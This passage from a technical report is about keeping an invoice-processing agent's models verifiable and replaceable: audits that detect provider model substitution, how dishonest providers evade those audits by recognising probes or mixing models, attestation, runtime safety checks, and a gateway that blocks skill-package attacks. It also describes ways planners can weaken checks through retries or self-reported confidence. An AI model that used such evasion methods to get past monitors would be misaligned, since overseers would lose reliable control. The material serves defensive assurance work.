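The company mainly needs to know whether the service has changed since the tests. In the last row, the company can't tell whether Anthropic served the right model in the first place, but that matters less to the reviewer. If the wrong model had answered from the first day, the evaluation gate would have tested that model too, and the results would still describe what is running.

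### How many calls a simple check needs

Suppose the company has a probe, such as a badly scanned invoice, that the approved model handles correctly 90% of the time and a cheaper substitute 60% of the time. It runs the probe $n$ times on the service and $n$ times on the reference. With the error rates used for the evaluation gate (a one-sided 5% error and 80% power), the number of runs per side is roughly

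$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ is the reference's pass rate and $p_2$ the service's. If the provider swaps every call, $p_2$ is 60% and 23 runs per side are enough. If it swaps one call in ten, the service passes $0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 87\%$ of the time, and the company needs about 1,400.

| Share of calls swapped | Service's pass rate | Runs needed per side |
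|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 23 |
| Half | 75% | 77 |
| One in five | 84% | 386 |
| One in ten | 87% | about 1,400 |
| One in 100 | 89.7% | about 125,000 |

If the provider substitutes another model on only a tenth of calls, the difference in pass rates is a tenth as large, and the number of runs needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of that difference. A probe that separates the two models more clearly needs far fewer runs. If the approved model always passed and the substitute always failed, 16 calls would give an 80% chance of catching a provider that substitutes on one call in ten. Such probes are hard to find, so researchers have looked for ways to get more information from each answer.

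### Comparing two piles of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compares the text of answers, because a pass-or-fail score discards most of what an answer contains. The test needs only ordinary access to the service and a source of reference answers.

The auditor sends both models the same prompts and collects two piles of answers. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. If one model wrote both piles, an answer should resemble those in the other pile about as much as those in its own. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures the departure from this:

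$$MMD = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}.$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each pile, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between the piles. To find out how large the statistic gets by chance, the auditor can repeatedly mix the piles, split them again at random and recalculate it.

Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages as prompts and collected about ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each. With these 250 answers from each side of the comparison, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models altered in various ways, including by quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones.

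The test also lost power when it compared characters instead of tokens, as an auditor must do if the API returns only text. It still detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time, but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate. It always detected models from outside the Llama family.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, although this doesn't prove that Perplexity ran another model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers in the study, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says nobody shared the results with any provider before publication.

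### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A provider that receives ten copies of the same odd prompt may suspect an audit. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the service only once and uses ordinary questions from real users. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 100 different prompts to the service and keeps one answer to each.
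2. A trusted copy of the model, running on the auditor's own machine, answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The trusted copy scores every answer. For each token, it works out how high that token stood in its own list of likely next tokens, and the score is the average logarithm of these positions. Predictable answers get low scores.
4. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 70 of them, its rank is 0.70. A random number breaks ties.
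5. If the service runs the same model, the 100 ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test (Cramér–von Mises) checks whether they are.

In symbols, suppose that $a_i$ of the $m$ reference answers to prompt $i$ score lower than the service's answer and $b_i$ score the same. The rank is then

$$r_i = \frac{a_i + U_i b_i}{m},$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of calls that went to an altered model from none to all, measured power at each share, and averaged the results. The table compares their test with the MMD test, using 100 calls to the service for each.

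| Model | 4-bit version, rank test | 4-bit version, MMD | 8-bit version, rank test | 8-bit version, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test does better on the 4-bit versions, but a test would score 0.05 from false alarms alone. Neither method can reliably detect the 8-bit models. Hidden instructions to ignore a model's safety rules were much easier to detect, and the rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 on those.

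The rank test is also less sensitive to harmless differences in formatting. Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test flagged the hosted version in every trial. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged it in 21% of trials. The rank test flagged it in 19% of trials even with the space missing.

The auditor has to run the approved model and see the probabilities it gives each token, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as Claude. The researchers also haven't tested the method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks.

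### Reading the probabilities behind a single token

Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few along with the text. A deployer can use these numbers to detect small changes in the model that might take hundreds of answers to show up in the text alone.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token back. The numbers vary a little between identical requests, because the provider processes other customers' requests at the same time and may use different machines. The auditor therefore repeats the request, averages the log probability of each candidate token, and compares the averages from two periods:

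$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}|.$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in each period, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Random reshuffling again shows how large $S$ gets by chance.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. With ten requests on each side of the comparison, the method ranked an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the MMD test. It could reliably detect the removal of a thousandth of a model's weights, while the MMD test could do so only when half were removed. One request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at their GPT-4.1 prices.

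However, few services support the method. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned log probabilities. A provider can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, though its own API still accepted one. The March 2025 comparison of providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock as returning no log probabilities, so the invoice company couldn't have used the method on Claude through either.

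Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody has confirmed any of these. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details, and the other two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new kind of graphics chip, so an alarm is a good reason to rerun the 300 test invoices but doesn't prove substitution.

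### Providers that try to pass the audit

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examines how well these methods detect a model change when the provider has a reason to hide it from tests, and the results are discouraging.

Several of these checks fail to detect a quantised version of the same model. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, and accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98% with the same kind of classifier when the models were unrelated. Benchmark scores were also close, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version 77.8%. Asking the model to identify itself didn't help either, because a model can typically give its family name and developer but not its size or precision, and a hidden instruction can make it claim another name.

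Checking whether a hosted model's answers exactly match those of a known copy also fails, even with randomness switched off. Across 100 questions to Llama and Gemma models, hosted services never exactly matched the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Random mixing weakens the tests further. If the provider uses the genuine model for a share $p$ of requests and a substitute with distribution $P_{sub}$ for the rest, the auditor sees

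$$P_{actual} = p\,P_{spec} + (1-p)\,P_{sub}.$$

When an 8-bit model answered 20% of the requests, the MMD test reported a substitution about as often as it would have with an honest provider.

A provider can also learn to recognise audits. It can send well-known benchmark questions to the genuine model and all other requests to the substitute. Audit probes may be easy to recognise. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) trained a simple text classifier that caught 98% of probes of four common kinds while wrongly flagging only 1% of real user requests.

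*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software-only method is both widely usable and reliable against a determined provider. Checking log probabilities is the strongest method it examines, but the provider can stop returning them, or return genuine ones only for requests that look like audits.

The later rank test partly addresses the concern that providers could recognize test prompts, since its prompts look like normal traffic. The 8-bit models remain hard to detect. That may not matter much on average, because a model that is hard to tell apart from the original usually performs about as well, but a small average difference is weak evidence of how the reviewer will handle a rare forged invoice. Mixing is more worrying, because a provider that sends one call in ten to a much weaker model does real damage on those calls, and the worked example shows how many runs it could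 take to notice.

### Testing the choice of tool

The tests so far analyze text, but an agent's model often returns only a tool's name and inputs. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the model's choice of tool as evidence of which model it is. They offer a model several tools that do the same thing under different names, such as `create_event`, `schedule_meeting` and `add_event`, and ask it to schedule a meeting. Models have stable preferences among such tools, probably because of their training.

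A full audit makes 1,000 calls, 50 in each of 20 situations, and costs under $1. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools each time and records how often the model picks each tool. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two sets of frequencies, and reshuffling sets the threshold. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 small open models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. It also works on closed models if the auditor has an official API to compare with.

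The paper's most useful result for a deployer is how often each test wrongly indicated that the model had changed. Wang and colleagues added three different system prompts to each of five models, without changing the weights, and the table shows the results for these 15 cases.

| Test | False alarms in 15 cases |
|---|---|
| Tool choices | 1 |
| Text similarity (MMD) | 10 |
| Rank test | 8 |

A system prompt of one blank space was enough to trigger the MMD test for three of the five models. Providers also add text to requests. Each response reports how many tokens the request contained, so the researchers compared this number with their own count for 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter. For 44% of the endpoints, the reported count didn't fit the model's official format. Any deployer who has the model's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) can make the same check almost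 for free.

Because the test covered only fifteen cases, the true false-alarm rate for tool choices could be as high as about 32%. The tool test was less reliable with longer instructions, and it raised false alarms for two of six models when the researchers added the sort of system prompt that an agent framework uses. An invoice company that audits a service through its own harness should therefore send the same instructions to the reference.

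When a hidden prompt causes an alarm, the weights haven't changed, so it would be wrong to accuse the provider of swapping the model. But rejecting $H_0$ is still correct, because the service no longer gives the answers that the company tested. The company might want both a text test to detect that something has changed and a tool test to help judge whether the model itself is different.

Like other such tests, the tool test can miss a substitute model that answers only some of the calls. When GPT-4o mini stood in for GPT-4o, the test detected the swap if the genuine model answered 40% of calls, but not if it answered half. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the test missed the swap even at 40%. A reseller could therefore send half the calls to the smaller model and probably pass. Both 8-bit models tried also passed the test.

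### Long conversations

An agent's requests usually include the history of earlier turns, which is long by the planner's eighth turn. Tian shows that this history can cause a test to miss a model substitution or report one that didn't happen.

A dishonest reseller could use the genuine model for the first few turns and a cheaper one afterwards. Switching after the fourth turn of an eight-turn conversation would save 52–61% of the bill, because later requests contain most of the text. The substitute then imitates the style of the earlier answers, much as agents copied their predecessors' habits in the study by Choi and colleagues. A classifier that normally detected Claude Haiku 5.5 served as Sonnet 5.5 in 87% of cases detected it in only 54% after such a switch.

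Short probes, such as asking for a random digit, still exposed the substitute, but they also flagged genuine models as substitutes. Gemma 3 27B usually picked 3 in a fresh conversation and 7 after a long one. When the reference answers came from fresh conversations, these probes flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long sessions and the genuine Gemma in all of them.

The auditor can fix this by giving the reference model the same history. At a chosen turn, the auditor sends the whole conversation to the official model four times and ranks the reseller's reply among the four answers. If the reseller is serving the official model, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. With four references, a single-turn test at the 5% level can catch at most 25% of substitutes. Combining four turns raised detection to 81% on average over six pairs of models, with false alarms in 5.6% of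 honest sessions. This takes 16 extra calls, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

The auditor needs access to the official model and must use the same settings and reasoning effort as the reseller. A company with that access could often buy from the official provider instead, so the method makes most sense for a company that has to use a reseller or a shared gateway and wants to check a few conversations each week.

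### What an alarm is worth

A company that runs one test a week at the 5% significance level will get two or three false alarms a year, on average, even if the provider never changes the model. Suppose one service in 100 has swapped its model and the test has 80% power. Out of 10,000 services, the test would flag 80 of the 100 that had swapped models and 495 of the 9,900 that hadn't, so only about one alarm in seven would be real.

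Repeating the test on new prompts makes its alarms more reliable. If the company acts only after two alarms in a row, about 72% of the services it flags will have swapped the model. This figure assumes that false alarms happen by chance. A hidden prompt or a missing space would cause a false alarm every time, so the company should check for such causes before it accuses a provider.

After a first alarm, the company can hold payments for human review while it repeats the test, even if it doesn't know who is at fault.

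### Hashes and signatures for weights the deployer holds

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can compute a hash of the weight files and compare it with the one in the registry. If the hashes match, the company can be almost certain that the weights are identical to those that passed the gate, whereas statistical tests give only probabilities.

Checking a model's hash takes little time and doesn't require a provider's cooperation. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision takes up about 140 gigabytes, which a machine that reads one gigabyte per second can hash in under three minutes. The check would also have stopped the trick that Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated, in which a stranger took over a model's name on a public hub, because the replacement would have had a different hash.

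On the first download, the company has nothing to compare the hash with, so it needs a digital signature. The publisher computes the hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that publisher and matches those files. The company has to get the public key from a source it trusts, and the publisher has to keep the private key secret, because anyone who stole it could sign any file in the publisher's name.

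After either check, a program could still load other files or reduce the precision of the weights as it loads them, and neither method would detect it. The company can reduce that risk by having the same program check the hash and load the model, and by recording the serving software and its settings in the registry.

A provider that hosts a model can fake its hash as easily as its name. The deployer can't see the files, so it can't tell whether the hash matches the weights that produced the answer.

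### Attestation for weights on someone else's machine

Hardware attestation tries to solve this problem. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that the machine's owner can't secretly read or alter. The basic exchange has four steps:

1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. That software can in turn hash the model's weights.
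2. The hardware signs these measurements with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
3. The invoice company checks the signature and compares the measurements with those in its registry.
4. The company opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment, and sends its request only if the check succeeded.

A valid attestation shows that the measured software and weights are running on genuine hardware. The provider can keep the weights private and publish only their hash, which lets the company check that the model answering today has the same hash as the one that passed the evaluation gate. Attestation also prevents the provider from mixing in another model, or from serving the approved model only when it recognizes an audit, as long as every connection ends in an attested environment and the measured software contains no rule for sending requests elsewhere.

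The company still has to know what the measured software does, so *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls for open-source serving software and a way to distribute and check model hashes. The company also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If somebody extracts a signing key or finds a flaw in the isolation, the attestation is no longer reliable. A gateway ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, so the gateway has to check the attestation and the agent has to trust the gateway.

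The paper measured the cost for Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

The last row matters most to a busy provider, and its 3% overhead is small. However, the test used a small model on a single chip. Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so their overhead could be higher.

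NVIDIA offers the necessary protection on its Hopper and Blackwell chips, and AMD and Intel make processors with similar features. Hardware is therefore less of an obstacle than providers' willingness to use it and publish measurements. Anthropic promises in its documentation to keep the same weights under one model name, but customers have to take this on trust. For a deployer who needs attestation in 2026, the most direct route is an open-weight model, which it can run itself on attested hardware or buy from a host that publishes its measurements.

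Researchers have also tried zero-knowledge proofs, which don't require trust in hardware. The provider proves that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for the planner, which makes several calls per invoice. Another method, TOPLOC, needs much less computation, but it also requires the provider's cooperation.

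### The right model can still be wrong for the job

Even perfect attestation only establishes which model and software answered. The hardware would have correctly reported the faulty sampling code that Anthropic ran in 2025, so the code would have passed if the deployer had approved that version of the software. If the deployer had approved only the earlier version, the mismatch would have warned it that the software had changed, which the model's name did not show.

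A signature has the same limit. It shows who published a model, and a publisher can sign a model with a hidden flaw.

With attestation, the company can check the model's identity on every connection, but it can only sample the model's behaviour, so it has to rerun its test invoices periodically even if every identity check succeeds. If the hashes match but the invoice results get worse, the cause is probably in the prompts, the tools or the invoices, and the company can leave the model in place while it investigates them.

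## Which designs keep models replaceable without losing the assurance?

The evaluation gate and the identity checks have to run again whenever a model changes. A deployer can reduce that work by building the agent so that fewer of its guarantees depend on the model.

### An older answer from control engineering

Aircraft engineers had a similar problem long before language models, because they wanted to use complex control software that nobody could fully verify. In a 2001 paper, Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, untrusted component with a simple, trusted one that can take over. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, says the combined system keeps the safety of the simple component and gains the features of the complex one.

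In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is unverified and a slow bubble sort that is proven correct. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper checks that the list is in order, which takes a single pass. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, so anyone can replace that program without a new proof.

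Flight control needs a different check, because software often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. But it can predict whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller could handle, and reject the command otherwise. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new controller and a secondary one based on the 747's control laws, by then in use for over 25 years.

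Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this kind of guarantee survives a change of the untrusted component, which could be a language model. In their design, a runtime check examines every action that the model proposes. The guarantee holds for any model if three conditions are met:

- The check works out which actions are acceptable from its own evidence, and every action it would accept is safe.
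- The model has no other way to act.
- When the check rejects a proposal, a fallback that someone has already verified takes over.

These conditions are easy to break by accident. For example, an engineer might let the invoice planner skip the check when the planner reports high confidence. A new planner that always reported high confidence would then always skip the check.

Retries are a less obvious danger. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 5% of bad payments, and the planner can submit another proposal after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that a bad payment gets through within ten attempts is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, and within 50 attempts it is 92%. Errors on near-identical proposals are probably related, which would lower these figures. But a new planner that retries more often could weaken the check even though nobody has edited it. The company can limit the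 number of attempts, or use fixed rules that always give the same answer to the same payment.

The theory covers only safety. A poor planner behind a perfect check would make no unsafe payments, but it might pay few invoices.

### Why language tasks are harder to protect

A program can confirm that a list is in order by reading through it once, but it has no such test for whether an invoice is honest. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail when designing it. Researchers who borrow from Simplex are therefore cautious about the guarantees they claim. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar check on the changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. Software strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.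 *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, also separates enforcement from judgement and states that it does not offer Simplex's formal guarantees.

Language tasks also have no equivalent of the bubble sort, which does the whole job but more slowly. No simple verified program can read an unfamiliar contract and decide whether the supplier has met its terms. The invoice agent's trusted fallback is to stop and ask a person, which is safe but slow.

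Missing evidence is a third problem, and Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any check. Suppose a letter asks the company to change a supplier's bank details. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the check accepts the change if the letter is forged, and $\beta$ the chance that it rejects the change if the letter is genuine. Let $\delta$ measure how well the available evidence separates the two cases, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never look alike. Then

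$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \geq 1.$$

If forged and genuine letters look so similar that $\delta$ is 0.1, a check that accepts at most 5% of forgeries must reject at least 85% of genuine changes. A better model that sees the same evidence has the same limit. The company needs either more evidence, such as a call to the supplier on a number it already has, or an action that is safe in both cases, such as holding the payment.

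Simplex is therefore most useful for the parts of an agent's job that someone can state exactly.

### Guarantees held in code

Some of the invoice company's rules are exact. The account must match the supplier database, the amount must not exceed the purchase order, and the company must not pay the same invoice number twice. If ordinary code enforces these rules just before payment, they apply no matter which model proposed the payment. The agent must also have no way to edit the supplier database, since Sha requires that the untrusted component can't corrupt the trusted one.

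*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) tests this design on an agent that writes investment briefings about large Korean companies. Code determines which company a question is about and which of 113 stored, sourced claims the answer may use. It also attaches the source links and writes the follow-up questions. The model only turns the selected claims into readable prose. If its output breaks the required format or rules, the harness discards it and fills in a template instead.

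One study ran 30 questions three times each with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 270 runs in total. Every run passed the checks enforced by code, which covered source links, follow-up questions, the audit record, leaks of internal data, and buy or sell recommendations. But only 198 runs passed every check, because the models' prose sometimes lacked a required part or a reference to an expected claim. The full pass rate was 86% for GPT-4.1 mini, 69% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Swapping one of these models for another would have kept the enforced rules but could have lowered the full pass rate by up to 20 percentage points.

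A second experiment kept Claude Sonnet 4 and changed how the rules were enforced. It added ten questions designed to provoke violations, such as a demand for a target share price, and ran all 40 questions three times.

| How the rules were enforced | Violations that reached the reader | Runs that passed the usefulness check |
|---|---|---|
| Harness with a template to fall back on | 0 | 120 of 120 |
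| Instructions in the prompt | 30 | 120 of 120 |
| External guardrail that could only pass, redact or refuse | 0 | 88 of 120 |

With instructions alone, all 30 runs of the provocative questions produced a violation. The external guardrail stopped the violations but blocked 28 of the 30 runs completely and also refused four ordinary ones. The harness probably did better because it had a template to fall back on. A guardrail with the same template might have done as well, so it may be useful to give every check a safe alternative to refusal.

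The results cover a narrow task in which the model had little freedom. For example, the code wrote the follow-up questions, so changing the model could hardly have affected them. The 270 runs used only the ordinary questions. Ahn and Kim tried the provocative ones only with Claude Sonnet 4, so the experiments don't show how well the rules on leaks and recommendations would hold if the other two models received such questions. Ahn and Kim also didn't test whether the stored claims were correct or whether the briefings gave good investment analysis.

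Code can also depend on a model without anyone noticing. The rule against paying an invoice twice compares invoice numbers, which the extractor reads from a scan. If a new extractor reads "O" as "0", the rule may miss a duplicate even though its code hasn't changed. After replacing the extractor, the company has to retest every rule that uses its output.

### A safety reviewer that can be replaced

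Many harmful actions are hard to describe in exact rules. An agent that can run commands can delete a folder in many ways, and a list of forbidden commands will miss some of them. A second model can judge what an action would do, but the deployer then relies on another model that may change.

In *ClawSentry*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a gateway that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, a language model reviews uncertain ones, and the few that remain go to a slower reviewer that can read files and the session's history. The reviewers can't run commands, change files or use the network, so an attacker who fools one gets a wrong judgement but no direct control of the computer. The gateway makes the final decision, and a reviewer can't overrule the most serious findings from the fixed rules.

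Wang and colleagues tried five models as the reviewer on the same 60 cases, keeping Codex with GPT-5.4 as the coding agent. The tests used skill packages, sets of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent, and each package hid an attack. The researchers excluded runs interrupted by technical faults.

| Reviewer | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|
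| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 of 54 (11%) | 15 of 54 (28%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 7 of 57 (12%) | 14 of 57 (25%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 of 55 (13%) | 14 of 55 (25%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 of 58 (17%) | 13 of 58 (22%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 of 58 (17%) | 10 of 58 (17%) |

Without ClawSentry, attacks on the same agent succeeded in 44.5% of all 155 benchmark cases, so any of the five reviewers was much better than no protection. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gateway, rather than one family of reviewer, sets the safety boundary.

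The test is too small to show that the reviewers are interchangeable. The gap between the best and worst is six points, but with fewer than 60 cases each, the true gap could plausibly be almost 20. A separate test suggests the choice of reviewer matters. When two models reviewed packages before the agent first used them, MiniMax M2.7 caught all 48 malicious ones, while Kimi K2.5 missed five. The invoice company should still test a new reviewer on its 299 forged cases.

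ClawSentry also worked when the coding agent changed and the reviewer stayed the same. Across five agents, attacks succeeded in 9–15% of cases with ClawSentry and 34–50% without protection. In another comparison, of 60 cases, a set of fixed rules from an open-source project reduced the attack success rate only from 58% with no defence to 57%. Ahn and Kim's code did much better because it had to protect only a few exact properties of a written answer.

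The gateway records what each refused action would have done, so it can detect a retry that seeks the same result through a reworded command or a different tool. Without this record, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 19%. The invoice harness could likewise record that the reviewer rejected a payment to a certain account and send any new proposal to pay that account to a person.

Blocking suspicious packages also worked better than warning about them. Attacks succeeded in 25% of cases when the gateway only added a warning and in 8% when it refused the package.

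The protection prevents agents from completing some useful work. On tasks with harmless packages, the agents still succeeded 98.7% of the time. With malicious packages, task completion fell by 5 to 15 points, partly because no person was available during the tests and every request for human review was treated as a refusal. The gateway called a reviewing model for about 14% of the actions it checked, so the extra model use was moderate. All the attacks came from existing benchmarks, and an attacker who had studied ClawSentry's rules might succeed more often.

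### A second model kept ready

If the agent's planner becomes unavailable, the company needs a second model that has already passed the evaluation gate for the same role and the same version of the harness. Neither code nor a safety reviewer can keep the agent working without a planner.

The second model should share as few dependencies with the first as possible. Another model from the same provider won't help if the provider has an outage, and a different provider's model may run on the same cloud. In IT Brew, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggests that companies consider a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models, or a balance between cloud services and their own machines. An open-weight model on the company's own hardware might be a weaker planner, but no provider can switch it off.

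Testing a second reviewer model takes 1,539 runs, which cost only about $55 at the earlier estimate of 3.6 cents per call. Keeping the approval current is more expensive, because each change to the prompts or tools requires tests with both models. An edit that helps one model may hurt the other. For example, someone may delete a safety instruction because the first model doesn't need it, even though the second relies on it.

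The company can send a small share of live invoices to the second model to keep it in use. A 5% share is ten invoices a day, enough to reveal an expired key or a change in the answer format. Collecting the 1,240 invoices needed for a proper comparison would take about six months at that rate, so live use can't replace the stored tests.

A second model may also share the first one's weaknesses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating components gives limited protection when the copies have related faults, which are common in learned software. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main concern in nuclear control systems is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is different designs. Even models from different companies may have learned from similar text. If the invoice company suspends its reviewer because a new kind of forgery fooled that model,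 it should test the second reviewer on the same kind of forgery before switching.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, argues that reliability depends less on how different the components are than on having a simple, reliable core. In the invoice agent, the limits in code protect the money, and a second model mainly keeps payments moving.

### Substitutes with less authority

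If no approved substitute exists, the company can use an untested model but limit what it is allowed to do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar aim for Simplex, in which engineers limit a learned component's authority to conditions where they can show that the system stays safe, so they don't have to verify the whole component.

The invoice company could link the planner's authority to the evidence for each model version:

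- A model that has passed the full gate works normally.
- A model that has passed only a short test can start payments that match a purchase order exactly, go to an account the company has paid before and are below $1,000. A person releases the rest.
- An untested model can only draft payments and emails, and a person sends them.

The limits have to be in the payment system's credentials. If the draft-only planner still has the key that sends money, an instruction not to use it works only if the model follows it. The registry entry for each model version should therefore determine which key the harness receives. ClawSentry similarly lets an operator record the authority a session needs, and text from a file or website can't expand that authority.

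The main drawback is staff time, about 17 hours a day if a person releases all 200 payments. If 70% of payments meet the conditions for the middle level, a person has to release only 60, which takes five hours.

Letting the substitute model draft payments is safer than letting it make them, but its provider still receives the suppliers' bank details. Staff who approve hundreds of drafts may also stop reading them carefully. The company can check this by adding a few forged drafts that can't lead to a real payment and counting how many the staff catch.

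### Changing models between tasks

The invoice agent can avoid most handovers between models by using the same models throughout each invoice. When an invoice arrives, the harness records the approved model version for each role and uses those versions until the invoice is finished. When a model is replaced, new invoices go to the new model while the old one completes the invoices it started. The company then doesn't have to test every point at which one planner might take over from another.

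Most invoices need only a few minutes, but some wait for a supplier's reply. If 5% of the 200 daily invoices wait three days, about 30 will be open at any time, and a planned change would need both models to run side by side for several days.

If the old model has already gone, the safest approach is usually to restart the open invoices. The harness gives the new planner the original invoice and a structured record of what has happened, without the old planner's reasoning, because models tend to copy the habits in the history they inherit. The record could contain:

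- each confirmed fact and its source, such as a phone call that confirmed new bank details
- each action already taken, such as an email to the supplier
- any question still waiting for an answer
- the model version that handled each step

The harness should look up purchase orders and account details again instead of relying on the old planner's summary. It also has to prevent repeated actions, which the payment system can do by giving each invoice a fixed identifier and rejecting a second payment with the same identifier.

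Task boundaries don't help with long-term memory. The new planner may read notes that the old one wrote about a supplier two years ago, so the company has to test the new planner with those notes.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it protects | What it costs | What still needs retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees in code | Exact rules, such as payment limits | Engineering work, and some legitimate payments held up | The model's own work, and any rule that uses its output |
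| Replaceable safety reviewer | Against harmful actions that take judgement to recognise | Extra model calls and some blocked work | The reviewer when it changes, and how a new planner responds to rejections |
| Second model kept ready | Continuity of service | Tests and prompt work for two models | Little on the day if the approval is current, otherwise the full gate |
| Substitute with less authority | Against irreversible actions by a poorly tested model | Staff time and slower payments | The full gate before the model gets normal authority |
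| Changes only between tasks | Against confusion and copied habits in half-finished work | Running two models for a while, or repeating some work | The new model's use of stored records and notes |

The invoice company should probably start with limits in code and a draft-only mode, because these protect it even from an untested model. It needs a second model if its staff couldn't process the payments themselves. A separate safety reviewer is most useful for agents that can run arbitrary commands, since exact rules cover little of what these agents can do.

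### When an approved model disappears

Suppose the planner's model stops answering on a Friday evening, and the provider says that it won't return soon. The company could follow these steps:

1. **Block automatic replacements.** The person on call marks the model as suspended in the registry, so the harness refuses calls to it and can't switch to an unapproved model.
2. **Find everything that used the model.** It may also be a fallback for another role, the judge in the evaluation gate or the model inside a supplier's tool.
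3. **Find out why it disappeared.** After an outage, past payments need no special check. If the provider withdrew the model because of a safety flaw, the company should recheck payments that the flaw could have affected and test any replacement for the same flaw.
4. **Pause the open invoices.** The harness lists each unfinished invoice and the emails and payments it has already sent.
5. **Choose a replacement.** If the second model's approval matches the current harness, it can take over after a quick test of its connection and answer format. If the approval is out of date, the model works with less authority.
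6. **Use a temporary exception if nothing is approved.** The exception lets an untested model draft payments but not send them. Staff start with the invoices due soonest.
7. **Restart the open invoices.** The new planner works from the originals and the structured records, and a person checks its first payments.
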